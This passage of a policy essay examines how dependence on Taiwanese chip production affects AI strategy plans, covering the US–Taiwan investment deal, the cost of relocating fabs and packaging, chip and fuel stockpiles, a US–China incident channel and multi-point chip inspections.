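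Finally, the premise may matter less because advanced AI may arrive before any conflict. This argument works well for a plan that ends in two years, since a 4% yearly risk adds up to only about 8%. But companies and governments will still need chips to test and run the AI after it arrives. The premise also matters most if the forecast is wrong and AI takes ten years.

Plans may also leave the premise unstated for diplomatic reasons. A detailed fallback could show Chinese planners where a blockade would do the most damage. Authors could keep those details private and still state the premise, which Beijing almost certainly knows already.

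### One premise, rewritten

Stating the premise can take little space. Phillips-Robins and colleagues set out their two Gulf war scenarios in one paragraph, and they publish their estimates even though they call them highly uncertain.

Anthropic could treat Taiwan the same way in *2028*, whose favorable scenario depends on growing chip output. Written as a condition, the assumption might read as follows, though the wording and numbers are illustrative and not Anthropic's.

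> This scenario requires Taiwan to keep exporting advanced chips through the end of 2028. We estimate a 15% chance (plausible range 8% to 23%) that a conflict will stop those exports. The condition is in danger if China demands to inspect ships or aircraft bound for Taiwan. It has failed if cargo flights from the island stop for 30 days. Readers should then stop relying on a lead of 12 to 24 months. The government should keep export controls in place and send Arizona's wafers to packaging plants outside Taiwan. Developers should reserve a fixed share of their installed chips for safety testing.

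The range comes from compounding two yearly risks used earlier, 4% for a conflict and 12% for a full blockade, over two years. Someone who trusts the US intelligence agencies' view of 2027 would choose a lower figure, but readers could at least see the disagreement.

Dewar calls the warning sign a "signpost," an event or threshold that shows an assumption is broken or dangerously weak. A demand for inspections would probably come before exports stopped. The price of war insurance is easier to track, but in the Gulf it jumped only after the fighting began.

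The fallback is the hardest part to write and probably the most useful. Almost no packaging plants outside Taiwan could take Arizona's wafers today, so in 2027 the government couldn't carry out that instruction. A policy team that noticed this gap would have a reason to recommend building packaging plants as well as export controls.

Someone also has to keep checking whether the condition holds. In *The Joker Is Wild*, an essay on military planning, the retired American brigadier general Marshall (2011) warns that staffs tend to stop managing assumptions once a plan is under way. Marshall wants them to link each important assumption to a decision and to prepare a "branch plan" in case it fails. Germany's planners before the First World War assumed that Britain would stay out and that France would fall in six weeks, and had no branch plan. Anthropic could review a condition about Taiwan whenever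 it publishes a risk report.

### The US–Taiwan deal

The largest effort to reduce dependence on Taiwan is a deal that American and Taiwanese representatives signed in January 2026. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%.

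The deal also rewards companies for building in America. A Taiwanese company that is building a US fab can import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying future duties on chips under Section 232, a national security trade law. Once the fab is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a fab designed for 30,000 wafers a month could import 75,000 duty-free wafers a month during construction and 45,000 afterward. To keep the larger allowance, a company has to start another fab or finish the first one slowly, although the higher rate applies only during an approved construction period.

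The tariff side of the deal is already uncertain. The US Supreme Court has struck down the reciprocal tariffs, and the Trump administration is replacing them with tariffs under another law, Section 301. In July it imposed a 10% rate on Taiwan (フォーカス台湾, *米国が新関税発動 台湾には10％適用 MFN税率には上乗せなし*, 2026). The US is also investigating whether 16 trading partners, including Taiwan, have too much industrial capacity (應, *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅 政院：對台美談判結果有信心*, 2026). Taiwan's ruling party insists that the 15% cap still holds, while the opposition urges caution (應, *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告 政院：有新進度將說明*, 2026). The chip allowances rest on a different law from the reciprocal tariffs, so they should survive the ruling, but their value depends on the size of the duties they spare companies from.

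In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion and 12 factories. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), officials credited the January deal. But TSMC had promised $165 billion of the total by March 2025, and its chairman, C.C. Wei, also cited strong demand from American customers. In September, Taiwan's economics ministry said Taiwanese firms planned to invest a further $20 billion, mostly in chips and AI servers, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026).

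### What moving production costs

Money is a smaller obstacle than time. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four points later. At its current revenue, three points are worth about $5 billion a year. Analysts cited by TrendForce expect prices at TSMC's American fabs to rise by more than 10%. If a wafer costs $18,500 and yields enough dies for 25 accelerators, a 10% increase adds about $74 to the cost of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

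Tariffs meant to speed up the move could raise AI companies' costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it, would cost a large American data center $172 million over its life, about as much as opening three months late.

TSMC has no firm schedule for its new Arizona investment, and Wei said progress would depend on the market. The company is also building 13 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan, so the island's share of production will fall slowly. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan's economics minister thinks the United States is unlikely ever to match TSMC's capacity on the island, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026) reports.

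Taiwan's government also intends to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). TSMC's Arizona plants could still supply AI developers, because today's accelerators don't use the company's newest process.

Packaging plants should come first. Wei told investors that packaging capacity is so tight that it limits customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from a rival method. Yet packaging, testing and several smaller items together get only 10% to 20% of TSMC's 2026 capital budget, while advanced fabs get 70% to 80%. A speaker quoted by the Taipei Times wants production of circuit boards and older chips to move as well, because China could otherwise use its hold on them to pressure everyone else. The speaker also worries that American permits and labor rules will slow the work.

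### Reserves of chips and materials

A stockpile of chips could maintain supply during a short blockade. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* argues that American industry uses far too many kinds of chip to store them like oil, and suggests a limited "smart" stockpile instead. Its proposals include multiyear Pentagon purchases of chips for critical weapons and a tax credit for companies that hold more chips than they normally need.

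Variety is less of a problem for AI, which relies on a few models of accelerator, but an accelerator in a warehouse earns nothing and soon becomes outdated. Three months of Nvidia's expected 2026 output is equivalent to about 5.75 million H100s. Leaving that much capacity idle would cost over $86 billion a year at H100 rental prices. TSMC tries to prevent even accidental stockpiles by checking that its customers' data centers will be ready for the chips.

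Unpackaged dies would be much cheaper to store, at around $740 per accelerator by the same wafer estimate. They would be useful only with spare memory and packaging plants outside Taiwan. The owner would also have to keep replacing old designs. TSMC has few wafers to spare, and Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, so a serious reserve of dies is unlikely for several years unless governments pay for priority.

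Chipmaking materials are easier to stockpile. Safety stocks helped TSMC through the helium shortage in 2026. Germanium is worth stockpiling too, because Chinese exports of it to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. A stockpile could be in place long before new suppliers are. Japan, for example, has spent 15 years trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

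### Keeping Taiwan's power on

Under a trade agreement that followed the January deal, Taiwan plans to buy $44.4 billion of American liquefied gas and crude oil from 2025 through 2029. It also plans to spend $25.2 billion on a category that includes generators, grid equipment and storage. Both figures come from the U.S. Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

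The second figure matters more in a blockade, because American tankers would be stopped too and Taiwan would need fuel that is already on the island. The fact sheet doesn't give a separate amount for storage.

In the four-month blockade described earlier, one more month of power for the fabs would save about 0.9 months of the world's accelerator output. It would also save TSMC about $13 billion in sales, though the company couldn't deliver the chips until the blockade ended. Coal is the quickest fuel to stockpile, while new gas tanks take years to build. Coal piles and gas tanks would both be attractive targets in a war, so storage is mainly a defense against a quarantine or blockade. Stored fuel would also keep hospitals running and make the government harder to coerce, because it could hold out longer.

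### Channels and inspections that survive a quarrel

The US–China incident channel announced in September would be more reliable if both governments promised in writing not to suspend it over other disputes. Technical staff could run it without publicity and exchange test messages every day, so they would notice a failure before anyone needed the channel. This would cost little more than their salaries and could start within months.

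No one could enforce such a promise. Beijing might refuse to give up a way of protesting, and either side could send false reports during a war. The exemption should therefore cover only urgent warnings, which both sides want to receive. It would be harder to negotiate and easier to break if it also covered broader talks.

Inspection schemes could also rely less on TSMC. Inspectors could record chips at the memory maker, the packaging plant, the server assembler and the data center, then compare the lists. If two independent counts each missed 10% of chips, only 1% would be missing from both. A government hiding chips would try to keep them out of both counts, so the real figure would be higher.

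Memory is a useful second checkpoint because only three companies outside China make most of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Such a system would need more inspectors and several years of preparation, and companies would have to reveal more about their customers. China's own memory makers would need separate inspections.

### Would moving the fabs leave Taiwan exposed?

Many people in Taiwan fear that the United States will care less about the island once it can make its own chips, and Beijing might expect the same. The Stimson Center finds that the Trump administration's forceful push to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

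Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries instead that TSMC's huge investment in Arizona could help drag America into a war with China by giving it a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan. The Stimson Center also expects closer business ties to strengthen American interest in the island, but welcomes this. If they are right, factories in Arizona may not weaken Taiwan's protection.

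American support also doesn't rest on chips alone. Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. Relying on chips for protection also has risks. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, argues that faith in the "silicon shield" has probably helped keep Taiwan's defense spending low.

The worry is most convincing for the next few years, when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Beijing has a reason to act early. Slowing construction would only prolong that period. It would be better to build packaging plants quickly while Taiwan adds fuel storage and strengthens its defenses. If this judgment is wrong, people in Taiwan would bear most of the danger, which is a good reason to give their government a real say in the pace of construction.

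### Which plans gain, and which lose?

| Measure | Plans to stay ahead of China | MAIM | US–China agreements | Company safety plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and materials stored in Taiwan | Helps | Helps a little | Helps | Helps |
| Protected AI incident channel | Helps a little | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Fabs and packaging outside Taiwan | Helps most | Mixed | Mixed | Helps |
| Reserve of AI chips | Helps | Hurts | Hurts unless declared | Helps |
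| Inspections at several points | Hurts secrecy | Helps | Helps most | Little effect |

Fuel storage and the incident channel are the best places to start for anyone who doesn't know which plan governments will follow. Storage makes a blockade less damaging without giving either country a new weapon, though Beijing may still dislike it. The channel lets both sides explain an accident that might otherwise look like an attack.

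New chip factories outside Taiwan would make agreements easier in some ways and harder in others. Chinese auditors could enter a fab in Arizona without anyone having to settle Taiwan's status, which removes one of Plan A's problems. But inspectors would have more sites to watch, and a halt would be easier to reverse if several countries could make and package their own accelerators. Under MAIM, the new factories would protect American AI from a blockade but remove a step from the escalation ladder.

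A chip reserve creates the sharpest conflict. It would help American developers keep working through a blockade, but for the same reason it would make threats of sabotage less effective. An undeclared warehouse of accelerators would look to a Chinese inspector just like preparation for a secret AI project. If the United States wanted both a reserve and an agreement, it would have to declare the chips and let inspectors count them.
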